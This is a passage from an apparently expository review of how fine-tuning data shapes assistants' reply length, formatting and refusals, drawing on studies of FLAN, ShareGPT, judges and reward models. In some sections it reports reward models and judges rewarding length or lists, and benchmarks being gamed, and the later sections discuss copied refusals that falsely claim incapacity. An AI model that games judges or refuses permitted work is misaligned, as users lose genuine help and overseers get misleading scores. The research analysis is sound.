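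Neither figure fully measures the pressure towards short replies. A model learns when to stop mainly from end markers, and each reply has one. Multiplying examples by exchanges gives about 883,000 replies in the mixture. FLAN supplies 11% of them, and therefore 11% of the end markers, though it provides hardly any of the prose. These shares also count all tokens equally, but an abrupt stop that the base model did not expect changes the weights more than a predictable word mid-paragraph.

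The 13B model trained on the mixture had a win rate of 56.5%, compared with 70.5% for ShareGPT alone. The 14-point drop cannot be attributed to FLAN alone, because the mixture adds six datasets to ShareGPT at once. Three of the others also did badly by themselves: CoT won 6.0% of its comparisons, Dolly 13.7% and Code-Alpaca 15.8%. The mixture is also almost three times the size of ShareGPT, so the model trained for longer.

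The mixture of only the four human-written datasets has the same problem, but more severely. Training on OpenAssistant alone gave a win rate of 58.1%, and adding FLAN, CoT and Dolly lowered it to 35.0%. FLAN and CoT together make up 80% of the examples in that mixture, so academic data probably caused most of the drop, but this comparison doesn't show how much each dataset contributed.

Despite its lower win rate, the larger mixture scored 40.5 on school mathematics, compared with 27.0 for ShareGPT. The gain probably came from CoT, which scored 40.0 by itself, while FLAN scored only 20.0. On MMLU, FLAN's strong point, the mixture and ShareGPT tied at 49.3.

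The human-written mixture also did better with human raters than with GPT-4 as the judge. In GPT-4's evaluation, a 65B model trained on the mixture had a lower win rate than the 7B Tülu model, 43.4% against 48.6%, but human raters found the 65B model's replies acceptable more often. They counted a reply as acceptable if it answered the request without serious errors or repetition, and a short reply can do that. The larger base model must have helped too.

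### Adding academic tasks to a chat dataset

Wang, Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, published in December 2023. They took 20,000 examples each from Alpaca, CodeAlpaca and P3, an academic task collection much like FLAN, and fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models on every combination of the three. GPT-4 then scored the models' replies to 1,180 test items on eight skills, from logical correctness to readability.

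| Training data | 7B average (out of 100) | 13B average (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| P3 | 45.8 | 47.8 |
| Alpaca | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| Alpaca + P3 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| CodeAlpaca | 57.4 | 62.4 |
| CodeAlpaca + P3 | 54.2 | 58.2 |
| Alpaca + CodeAlpaca | 61.2 | 65.6 |
| All three | 59.6 | 61.4 |

Adding P3 lowered the score in every case. The average drop across the Alpaca and CodeAlpaca pairs was 2.8 points for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger. P3 was added without removing any Alpaca data, so a loss of Alpaca data does not explain the drop. Having more to learn does not explain it either, because adding 20,000 CodeAlpaca examples to Alpaca raised the score by 0.6 and 1.6 points. This is good evidence that the academic data itself did the harm. At these proportions, the harm was modest compared with the gap of about 15 points between Alpaca alone and P3 alone.

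At 7B, the P3 and Alpaca models scored almost the same for logical correctness (47.2 and 47.6), but the P3 model scored much lower for completeness (29.0 against 48.0). This is what one would expect from a model that often gives the right answer and nothing else.

But the model trained on P3 alone also scored lowest for conciseness, at 68.6 compared with Alpaca's 81.6. Short replies alone would be unlikely to lower a conciseness score. GPT-4 may have marked down replies that left out what the user needed, or the P3 model's replies may have been poor in ways unrelated to length.

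In the 2023 comparison of twelve datasets, academic collections did worse than their reply length alone would predict. CoT and Baize have replies of almost the same length, about 53 tokens, yet Baize's win rate was more than three times as high. Unnatural Instructions, a dataset written by an earlier OpenAI model, has shorter replies than FLAN, at 23.6 tokens, but won 8.4% of its comparisons, while FLAN won 3.2%. One likely reason is the prompts. FLAN's average 356 tokens and are mostly passages to classify or search, while Alpaca's average 28. A model trained on FLAN therefore gets little practice at answering the kinds of requests people make of a chat assistant.

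### Choosing among the old examples

More recent work has tried to identify which examples in the academic collections are worth keeping. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) sorted a tenth of FLAN and a tenth of Natural Instructions by four measures: the total length of an example, the ratio of reply length to prompt length, how closely the reply matched the prompt in meaning, and how many uncommon words the reply contained. For each measure, they split the data into thirds with equal numbers of tokens and fine-tuned the base models Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each third.

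The ratio of reply to prompt was the most dependable guide. Models trained on the top third by this measure predicted held-out replies best, and GPT-4-style grading by a language model placed them near the top for both datasets and both base models, although the grades for the different thirds overlapped heavily. To check whether the ratio was a proxy for something else, Necula and colleagues removed the FLAN examples whose replies best matched their prompts and sorted the rest by ratio again, which hardly changed the results. When they instead removed the examples with high ratios and sorted the rest by match in meaning, the middle third lost its earlier advantage.

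In FLAN, 85.5% of the best examples, those with the highest ratios, were in the shortest third by total length, so a typical one would be a brief request with a fuller answer. These are the items in an academic collection that most resemble Alpaca.

However, the main measure, prediction error on held-out text, favors training on relatively long replies. The error is normally averaged over tokens, so long replies count for more, and training on relatively long replies prepares a model to predict them. Each run also used a single random seed. The experiment tests which parts of FLAN to keep, so it doesn't show whether an assistant is better off without the dataset. Necula and colleagues warn against using the ratio as a universal filter because it would remove correct and useful short answers.

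Selecting examples by reply length alone can give very poor results. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this and other selection methods on low-rated examples from a pool that included 100,000 from FLAN V2. With Llama-3.1-8B, selecting by length gave the best benchmark average of any selection method, 57.0. With Mistral-7B it gave one of the worst, 42.7, and the MMLU score fell to 25.4, about what guessing would get on four-option questions. Each result came from one run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

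### Short answers in vision models

Developers of models that read images had the same problem for the same reason. They wanted assistants that could discuss a picture, but the largest supply of questions and answers about pictures came from visual question answering (VQA) benchmarks, where the reference answer is usually a word or two.

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper on LLaVA-1.5, gives an example from InstructBLIP, an earlier system trained on both VQA benchmarks and natural conversations about images. When shown a strange picture and asked whether it was unusual, with a request to explain in detail, InstructBLIP replied "yes".

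Liu and colleagues give two explanations for InstructBLIP's short answers. First, the prompts in the training data used a bare "Q: … A: …" format that didn't indicate whether a short or a long answer was wanted. Second, InstructBLIP's developers froze the language model and trained only a small module that passes it information about the image, and that module may have lacked the capacity to control the length of the replies. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper does not test them separately.

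*Cambrian-1* (2024), a report on a later family of vision models, calls this the "answer machine phenomenon", in which a model does very well on VQA benchmarks but gives curt replies in conversation. The developers suspected that the many short VQA answers in their data were the cause. The model could still write at length when the user pressed it, so the training had changed its default more than its ability.

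### Stating the wanted format in the prompt

For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues kept the short answers in the VQA training data but added a sentence to the end of each question: "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." For multiple-choice items, they used a similar instruction to answer with the letter of the correct option.

The loss formula suggests why this should work. In the earlier example of the dropped drink, the end marker after "yes" had a loss of 3.00 because the model gave it a low probability. If the prompt had asked for a single word, and the model could already follow such a request, it might have given the end marker a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. The model would then have little left to learn, and whatever it did learn would be tied to the request for brevity, which most users never make.

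Liu and colleagues have some evidence that the model could already interpret the format sentence. Before any training on visual instructions, they asked it the color of a man's shirt. It answered in a full sentence, but when they added the format sentence, it answered "Yellow."

Their measurements only partly support this account. The original 7B LLaVA scored 809.6 on MME, a short-answer benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images. Adding a VQA dataset raised the score to 1197.0, and adding the format sentence raised it again, to 1323.8. Scores on MM-Vet, their test of natural conversation about images, changed much less, from 25.5 to 27.7 and then to 26.3. So the VQA data did not hurt conversation in their model, and the format sentence, if anything, lowered the conversation score slightly.

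*Cambrian-1* compares models trained with and without such format prompts and reports that the prompts left benchmark performance unchanged and dramatically improved conversation. It supports the claim about conversation with sample exchanges rather than a score. The samples are persuasive, but they don't show how often the model trained with the prompts still answered curtly.

The same remedy should also work for text. Some FLAN items already include a weak version of it, a list of options, and a developer could add an explicit request for a one-word answer to the rest. This takes almost no work, keeps the original answers, and needs no other model. The assistant can't learn to write good long answers from this, though, so the mixture still needs examples of them.

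### Rewriting the old answers

The alternative is to replace the short answers with fuller ones. Microsoft's Orca (2023) learned from explanations written by GPT-4, and the Olmo 3 team had newer models write new answers to old FLAN prompts. In vision, *Visual Instruction Tuning with Polite Flamingo* (2023) describes a model that rewrites terse annotations as politer replies. Its developers automatically degraded good replies and trained the model to restore the originals. They then used it to rewrite annotations from many vision datasets, filtered the results, and trained an assistant on them.

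*Reformatted Alignment* (2024) presents a more cautious method, ReAlign, designed to keep the content of the original answer. People first write a preferred layout for each of 46 kinds of task, such as writing an email or solving a mathematics puzzle. A classifier then identifies the kind of task, and for questions that depend on facts, a web search collects evidence. A language model such as ChatGPT rewrites the old answer to fit the layout. The method keeps the old answer if the new one is less than half as long, and for exam problems it rejects any rewrite that lacks the correct result.

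On Alpaca, rewriting changed about 30% of the answers and raised the mean length only from 65.5 tokens to 72.4. LLaMA-2-13B's win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, rose from 46.1% to 49.2%. The gains did not depend on longer training replies. No Robots, a human-written dataset, kept almost the same mean length after rewriting, and the win rate rose by 3.9 points. Open-Platypus, a collection of mostly science and logic questions, became 8% shorter, and the win rate still rose by 2.5 points.

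ReAlign had its largest effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Rewriting the training solutions increased their mean length from 131 to 328 tokens and raised LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy from 46.8% to 56.6%. Based on further experiments, the paper attributes the gain more to the solutions' clearer organization than to their length.

When only 5% of the Alpaca data was in the new format, the model made 67% of the gain in general chat quality that it made with all of the rewritten answers. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to undo a habit without rewriting a whole dataset. It may also help explain how a dataset with a small share of the tokens can affect an assistant's manner, although the experiment tested good formatting, not terseness.

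None of the five datasets in those experiments consists mainly of one-word labels. A rewriting model can reorganize a worked solution, but when FLAN's answer is only "yes", the model has to supply the reasons itself, and the result is closer to a new answer than to a reformatted one.

Yang and colleagues used data closer to that case. They had GPT-4o-mini rate about 300,000 legacy examples, a third of them from FLAN V2 and the rest from Alpaca, OpenAssistant, Dolly and WizardLM, a set of instructions written by ChatGPT. After they removed items that depend on exact layout, such as code and tables, 123,786 low-rated examples remained. Rewriting these one at a time raised the average score across five benchmarks only slightly, from 45.7 to 46.1 with Mistral-7B and from 51.8 to 52.7 with Llama-3.1-8B.

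A more elaborate procedure did better. It combined related examples into new questions and answers, checked each for missing information, and sent faulty ones back for repair up to twice. Training on the 54,888 resulting examples gave averages of 52.2 and 57.4. But as Yang and colleagues point out, the procedure also changes which tasks are in the data, so better answers may not fully explain the higher scores. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and they don't show whether the new models wrote fuller replies in conversation.

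The researchers checked 30 of the new examples by hand and judged 28 of the questions clear, but only 18 of the answers faithful and consistent. People have usually done some checking of the one-word answers in a benchmark's key, but not of the explanations a model adds later. An assistant trained on those explanations may give longer replies that are wrong more often.

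## Long answers inherited from ChatGPT conversations

The average reply in ShareGPT is more than ten times as long as the average reply in FLAN. If assistants learn how long their replies should be from these datasets, ShareGPT should make them wordy, and recent assistants are wordy. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 models often wrote more than ten times as much as the reference answer, while older GPT-3 models mostly wrote one to three times as much. The extra text can do harm as well as waste time. On five of six tasks in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), simulated conversations with the shortest replies scored 10 to 50% higher than those with the longest.

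Assistants may also give long answers because of selection by judges, whether people or models, who may prefer long replies. Developers use judges' preferences for preference tuning and to decide which datasets and models to build on. Training on shorter replies should fix wordiness if it comes mainly from copying, but the wordiness should return at the next stage if it comes mainly from this kind of selection.

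### Copying ChatGPT's manner

In 2023 many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its replies. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training GPT-2 and LLaMA 7B and 13B on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT examples, about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers.

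To measure style, they compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's replies to the same prompts. They also compared ChatGPT's replies with a second set of its replies to those prompts, which gives a rough ceiling on similarity.

| Measure | Plain LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
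| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation of reply length with ChatGPT's | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Part of the jump from the first column to the second may only reflect the base model learning to answer at all. The later rise in lists, from 50% to 81%, is harder to explain that way, because only the amount of ChatGPT text changed. The length correlation shows that the models tended to write longer answers to the same prompts as ChatGPT did, but not that their average length matched ChatGPT's.

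About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the models' replies as equal or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, training on the main dataset lowered the 13B model's score from 20 to 15 and the 7B model's from 17 to 10. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, and that raters had mistaken confidence for accuracy.

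The drop on Natural Questions is weaker evidence than it looks. The test requires an exact match with a short reference answer, so extra words lower the score even more than on TyDiQA. When the researchers trained on 6,000 ChatGPT answers of a few words each, the 13B model's score rose to 27, close to ChatGPT's own 31, though some of that gain may again come from format. But the main dataset didn't improve coding or MMLU scores either. Wang and colleagues did find that training on ShareGPT raised LLaMA 13B's MMLU score, but they tested it without the worked examples that Gudibande and colleagues put in the prompt.

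### Training on the longest examples

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues varied length more directly in *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest replies. For comparison, they fine-tuned separate copies of the same base model on all of Alpaca, on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 had rated highest, and on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had selected or written by hand. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a harder version of the benchmark that compares each model's replies with GPT-4 Turbo's.

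| Training data | Mean reply length (characters) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 586 | 2.74 |
| 1,000 highest-rated Alpaca examples | 745 | 2.69 |
| LIMA | 1,360 | 2.74 |
| 1,000 longest Alpaca examples | 1,810 | 3.16 |
| The same 1,000, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 1,732 | 6.00 |

The second and fourth rows are good evidence of copying. The two models had the same base model, teacher and number of examples, and neither had preference tuning, but the one trained on long replies wrote 2.4 times as much. Different instructions may explain some of this gap, since a request for an essay gets a longer reply than a request for a synonym. Models don't copy length in proportion, however. LIMA's training replies are more than twice as long as the longest Alpaca ones, but the LIMA model wrote less, though it wrote more when the base model was Mistral-7B.

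In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the longest-examples model beat the LIMA model 46.3% of the time and lost 28.3%, with ties making up the rest. Zhao and colleagues argue that GPT-4's bias toward long answers does not explain such wins. In one test, they prevented the competing Alpaca models from ending a reply before the 150th token, and those models still lost. This isn't very convincing, because a model forced to continue past its natural stopping point will probably produce padding. A better test used prompts to bring two Mistral models to similar lengths, 184 and 197 tokens, and the model trained on long examples still won. The Llama version also won 71.0% of 425 human judgments against the model trained on all of Alpaca, although the raters were told to ignore length and may have found that hard to do.

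The rewritten examples nearly doubled the win rate without making replies longer, so length alone can't explain the scores. But the rewriting prompt suggested adding bullet points, and judges may reward those too. Both studies used models that are now far out of date, and their win rates are a poor guide to current assistants. Their comparisons are still useful because so few later experiments isolate the effect of the training replies.

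### Correcting a judge for length

In their 2023 comparison of datasets, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between a model's AlpacaEval win rate and the average number of different tokens in its replies. They doubted that GPT-4, the judge, was choosing winners by token count alone, since it did well on other tasks. The correlation doesn't show whether they were right, because the datasets with long replies also came from better teachers.

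In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed only the prompt given to GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate against its own ordinary replies, which is 50% by definition, rose to 64.3% when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when it asked for concise replies. Some concise replies may have left out useful material, but a benchmark is easy to game if one sentence in the prompt can change the score this much.

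Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both replies had the same length. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that the model's reply wins is

$$P(\text{win}) = \operatorname{logistic}\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta$ is how much longer its reply is, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. After fitting the formula to the judge's decisions, one sets $\Delta$ to zero and recomputes the win rate.

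Suppose a model is slightly worse than the baseline, with $\theta = -0.4$, and the length effect is $\phi = 1$. Let $s$ be 600 characters and ignore the instruction term. If the replies are equally long, the sum is −0.4 and the model wins 40% of the time. If the model's reply is 600 characters longer, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76, the sum is 0.36, and the model wins 59% of the time. Another 600 characters would raise the uncorrected rate only to 64%.

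The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, as one would expect if their developers had, knowingly or not, tuned them to the judge's preferences. One older GPT-4 model with short replies rose from 15.8% to 30.2%.

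A regression can't separate padding from useful detail, though. If a model's longer answers are also more useful, the formula may attribute some of that usefulness to length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the two separately, using 50 replies lengthened with filler and 25 full answers cut to about 40% of their length. Three judges preferred the filler on balance, with bias scores between 0.24 and 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. They also chose the full answer over the cut one 88 to 100% of the time.

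### Reward models

A judge's preference changes a model's habits only if someone trains on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to score replies, using pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They then train the assistant to write replies that score higher.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to LLaMA 7B models that had already been through SFT. Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions, and from 59 to 94 in conversation. Each comparison is between the same model before and after the method was applied, so copying during SFT can't explain the growth.

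They then compared rewards only among replies of similar length, in bands of 20 tokens. Just 2% of the improvement in reward remained for general questions, compared with 27% for conversation and 53% for technical questions, where replies were already close to the length limit. In another experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On general questions, simulated judges preferred the resulting model to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the real reward model.

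But length-only training did more than add words. The resulting model's replies to general questions averaged 118 tokens, yet they won more often than the longest of eight SFT replies, which averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a penalty for diverging too far from the original model kept the new one from simply repeating itself, so it had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

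The preference data leaned only slightly towards longer replies, but the reward model's scores for general questions correlated with length at 0.72. Balancing the data by length brought this correlation to −0.13. It also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, which suggests the model had learned little besides length.

Newer reward models appear less dependent on length. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model scored five replies to each of 5,000 prompts. The highest-scoring reply was also the longest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and the correlation between score and length was 0.31. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of 0.37 and 0.27 for two other reward models. Some correlation is reasonable, because a fuller reply is often better.

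*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite replies, exaggerating one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Reward models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one reply was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Reward models therefore seem to pick up the preference for lists from people and strengthen it.

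Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced these biases by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated reply is labeled as the worse one. The average gap between how often the models and people preferred the exaggerated version, across five features, fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models' scores on a general test of reward models changed little.

### Reply length in recent training stages

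Developers still see models copy long replies. For *Ministral 3* (2026), a family of models, the French company Mistral added long reasoning traces to a chat model's SFT data. A larger share of traces improved science and mathematics scores, but the model also began to reflect excessively, talk to itself and backtrack in its replies.

Later training stages can lengthen or shorten replies. In *DeReason* (2026), a model gave very long replies to reasoning problems after SFT, and reinforcement learning shortened the high-scoring ones from about 4,200 tokens to 3,000. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), where language models graded answers to legal and financial questions, average length grew from about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens to 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000. By the end, between 35% and 96% of replies were cut off. The experiment could not show whether the added length was useful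 detail or padding.

Preference tuning has no built-in tendency to lengthen replies, but it will do so if the preferred replies are usually longer. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), where the preferred replies were short and the rejected ones long, ordinary DPO produced answers of about 15 words. A version designed to ignore such differences in style produced answers of about 200 words at its best checkpoint and 382 at its last.

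Ai2 found a bias toward longer answers in some of the preference data for *Olmo 3* and filtered the pairs by length before DPO. The length-controlled win rate of its 7B reasoning model rose from 43.9% after SFT to 50.6% after DPO and 52.1% after reinforcement learning. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain these gains, although controlling for it doesn't remove a judge's bias toward headings or lists.

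### Stock phrases and formatting

Students may pick up a teacher's grammatical habits as well as its answer length. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tested this by reducing text to sequences of parts of speech, such as an article followed by an adjective and a noun. The researchers picked the ten sequences most characteristic of each candidate teacher, then counted how often each appeared in replies from students whose real teacher was known. Students tended to reproduce their own teacher's sequences more than those of other candidates. This held for mathematics and conversation in models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, and for mathematics in models of 7 to 8 billion. The conversation results make it less likely that students were only copying the standard layout of a mathematics solution.

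Some habits are visible without statistical analysis. In a sample of 200 mathematics solutions from each teacher model, *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found numbered "Step" headings in every solution by Llama-3.3-70B, about seven per solution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its solutions. These counts cover only the teachers, not the models trained on their replies. A developer can also suppress such markers by giving the teacher a carefully designed prompt before collecting its replies.

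In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared Olmo 3 7B with Tülu 3 8B after each training stage to see when a model acquires its conventions. Many of the differences between the two became pronounced during SFT. Later stages increased the differences in headings and in stock openings and closings, but reduced the difference in list density. SFT therefore seems to give a model much of its style, which later training then modifies. Because the two models also have different base models, this comparison can't trace a habit to a particular dataset.

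Base models can contribute habits of their own. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted em dashes in essays by twelve assistants. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per thousand words and Meta's Llama models used none, while a sample of published human essays averaged 3.2. The Llama 3.1 8B base model used 0.49 per thousand words and also produced headings and other formatting without any chat training. Freeburg attributes the differences between companies mainly to reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the study compared a base model with a finished assistant, so SFT could equally have removed Llama's dashes.

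### How copying and selection compound

ChatGPT had gone through preference tuning, so a model that copies its long replies may be inheriting the effects of that tuning. Selection can then happen again when a model writes several replies, a judge tends to pick the longer ones, and developers train the next model on those.

A small bias toward longer replies has a modest effect in each round. Suppose the lengths of a model's replies to a prompt are normally distributed, with an average of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50. Of two random replies, the longer will average 228 tokens and the shorter 172. If a judge picks the longer one 60% of the time, the kept replies will average 0.6 × 228 + 0.4 × 172, or about 206 tokens. If each new model copies the kept replies exactly and the standard deviation grows in proportion to the average, the average reaches about 264 tokens after ten rounds.

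The bias in this example is realistic, since the kept replies are about 6% longer than the discarded ones and the gap in *PIKA* was 7.5%. Preference tuning can lengthen replies much faster, because it trains on the contrast between two replies and can push a model to write more than either. In Singhal and colleagues' experiment, one stage of reinforcement learning more than doubled the length of replies to general questions.

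ShareGPT had the highest AlpacaEval win rate of the twelve datasets that Wang and colleagues compared, and Zhao and colleagues recommended training on the longest replies as the default baseline. A developer who followed either result would have passed on long replies through the choice of data alone, without any preference tuning. It is unknown how much this has contributed to current wordiness, because none of these studies tracked reply length through successive generations of training data.

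### An experiment to separate the causes

Zhao and colleagues changed the SFT replies and used no preference tuning. Training on the longest Alpaca examples instead of the highest-rated ones made the model's replies about 2.4 times as long. Singhal and colleagues started from the same SFT model each time and changed the reward, and reinforcement learning made replies up to 2.3 times as long. The models, prompts and measures differed too much to compare the two results fairly. A better experiment would vary both the SFT replies and the reward.

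A team could start with one base model, ideally trained on web text from before ChatGPT, and have a single teacher write a short and a long reply to every prompt. People would check that both replies made the same points. The team would train one copy of the model on the short replies and another on the long ones, then split each copy into three branches: no further training, preference tuning on pairs of equal length, and preference tuning on ordinary pairs. The team would run each branch several times.

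Measuring every model on the same new prompts would make the results easy to interpret. Suppose the two SFT models averaged 150 and 400 tokens. If ordinary preference tuning brought both to about 350, selection during that tuning would be determining the final length, and shortening the SFT data would have little effect. If they ended at 170 and 420, the difference copied from the SFT data would have remained. The equal-length pairs would show whether preference tuning lengthens replies even when length can't help a reply win.

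To test whether the length increase compounds, the team would continue for several generations, with a judge choosing the replies used to train each new model. A control series would train on randomly chosen replies. If replies grew longer only in the judged series, the team would repeat that series with a length-corrected judge to measure how much of the growth came from the judge's preference for longer replies.

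## Refusals and disclaimers copied from earlier assistants

A developer who trains on ChatGPT's conversations also trains on the replies in which ChatGPT declined to help. Some of these are safety refusals, where ChatGPT could have answered but OpenAI's policy was against it. In others, ChatGPT said it couldn't do something, such as browse the web or view an image. That may have been true of ChatGPT, but it becomes false when a model that can do these things learns to repeat it. A reply may also contain a disclaimer such as "As an AI language model", which isn't a refusal and can precede a complete answer.

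Disclaimers, apologies and refusals often occur together. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) describes a set of GPT-4 answers, about 15% of which contained phrases like "an AI" or "my knowledge update". After such a phrase, GPT-4 usually apologized, said it couldn't answer, and then answered anyway in more general terms.

### Sorting refusals by their reasons

von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, collected 8,650 refusals from public training datasets and sorted them into 16 categories. The "should not" categories include illegal requests, privacy and explicit content. The "cannot" categories cover missing abilities, faulty premises and missing information. Some of the "cannot" refusals would be right for any assistant, since no model can fix a program that the user forgot to attach. Others, such as being unable to draw a picture or not knowing about a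 recent election, depend on what the teacher could do and when its training data ended.

LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, supplied 4,894 of the refusals. ShareGPT supplied 884, Alpaca 120 and Dolly 27. These counts are not rates, because the researchers searched for text similar to a few known refusals and will have missed some. Still, refusals seem rare in Alpaca and Dolly, where those found make up about 0.2% of each dataset.

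Four people independently labeled 501 of the refusals, and all four chose the same single category for only 27% of them. Agreement was low partly because the sample deliberately included unusual cases and partly because many replies declined without giving a reason. A curator who wants to keep safety refusals and delete outdated statements of incapacity will often have to guess which is which.

### How curators removed the phrases

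UltraChat is a set of 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on all of it. The model tended to begin replies with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when the user only asked how to clean a car. They then filtered the data for helpfulness and removed such replies, which left about 200,000 conversations. The filters had other purposes too, so the 86% reduction doesn't show how common the disclaimers were.

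*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) applied a phrase filter to the training mixture for Tülu 2, an earlier Ai2 assistant. The mixture combines ShareGPT with FLAN, OpenAssistant, GPT4-Alpaca and other datasets. The researchers deleted examples containing phrases such as "I apologize, but" and "I am an AI language model and do not", which left about 300,000 examples. They did this because they were about to add their own safety data and didn't want the model to learn refusals that contradicted each other.

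The commonly used public copy of ShareGPT still contains refusals. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used text patterns to sort the dataset's conversations into six types, one of which was refusals. The final sample had 1,617 conversations, drawn equally from each type, so at least about 270 must have matched the refusal patterns.

Developers reusing WildChat have filtered both sides of the conversation. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2 removed messages containing certain keywords, such as "OpenAI", from all its datasets, and sampled 100,000 prompts from the 241,307 WildChat conversations with GPT-4 that it had considered. Ai2 chose WildChat over ShareGPT for legal reasons, because ShareGPT's users had never agreed to let anyone train on their conversations. *WildReward* (2026), which describes building a reward model, filters the users'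 messages in a later release of WildChat. It removes requests that need images, web searches or running code, requests about a missing document, and questions like "Who are you?"

Filtering the requests is a good way to remove outdated claims that the assistant can't do something, because it works however the teacher worded them. But an assistant that can search the web then gets no training on those requests unless the developer adds new examples with correct answers.

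### What phrase filters miss and what they delete

A phrase filter misses refusals with unfamiliar wording. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) estimates that "I can't" covers about 88% of refusals by a single model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Refusals in a collection of conversations with many models will be more varied. Other replies avoid the request without refusing it. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that MPT-7B-chat often answered malicious requests with "I'm not sure what you're asking", a common reply in its training data. A filter that looks for apologies and disclaimers would leave this reply in.

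The same filter can delete refusals that a developer would want. When Bianchi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how to respond to a request for a guide to burglary, its answer began "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model, I cannot". The refusal is justified, but it contains wording that curators search for. "I apologize, but" can also introduce a correction of an earlier mistake. The filter checks only the reply, so it can't separate justified refusals from unjustified ones.

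A trained classifier can take the request into account. *WildGuard* (2024) presents a model that judges whether a request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. A curator could use it to keep refusals of harmful requests and delete the other refusals. Curators can also edit replies instead of deleting them. For the GPT-4 answers in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, researchers used pattern matching to find suspicious phrases, checked each case by hand, and cut only the words about being an AI. This preserves the rest of the answer, but it would be slow for a million conversations.

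### How much refusal data changes a model

Bianchi and colleagues measured the effect of adding different numbers of refusals to the training data. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot, then had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them as instructions and write safe replies, most of which were refusals. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or all 2,000 of the new ones. The experiment directly tests whether a model learns to refuse from an earlier assistant's replies, since the refusals came from one of OpenAI's chat models and LLaMA 7B was a base model.

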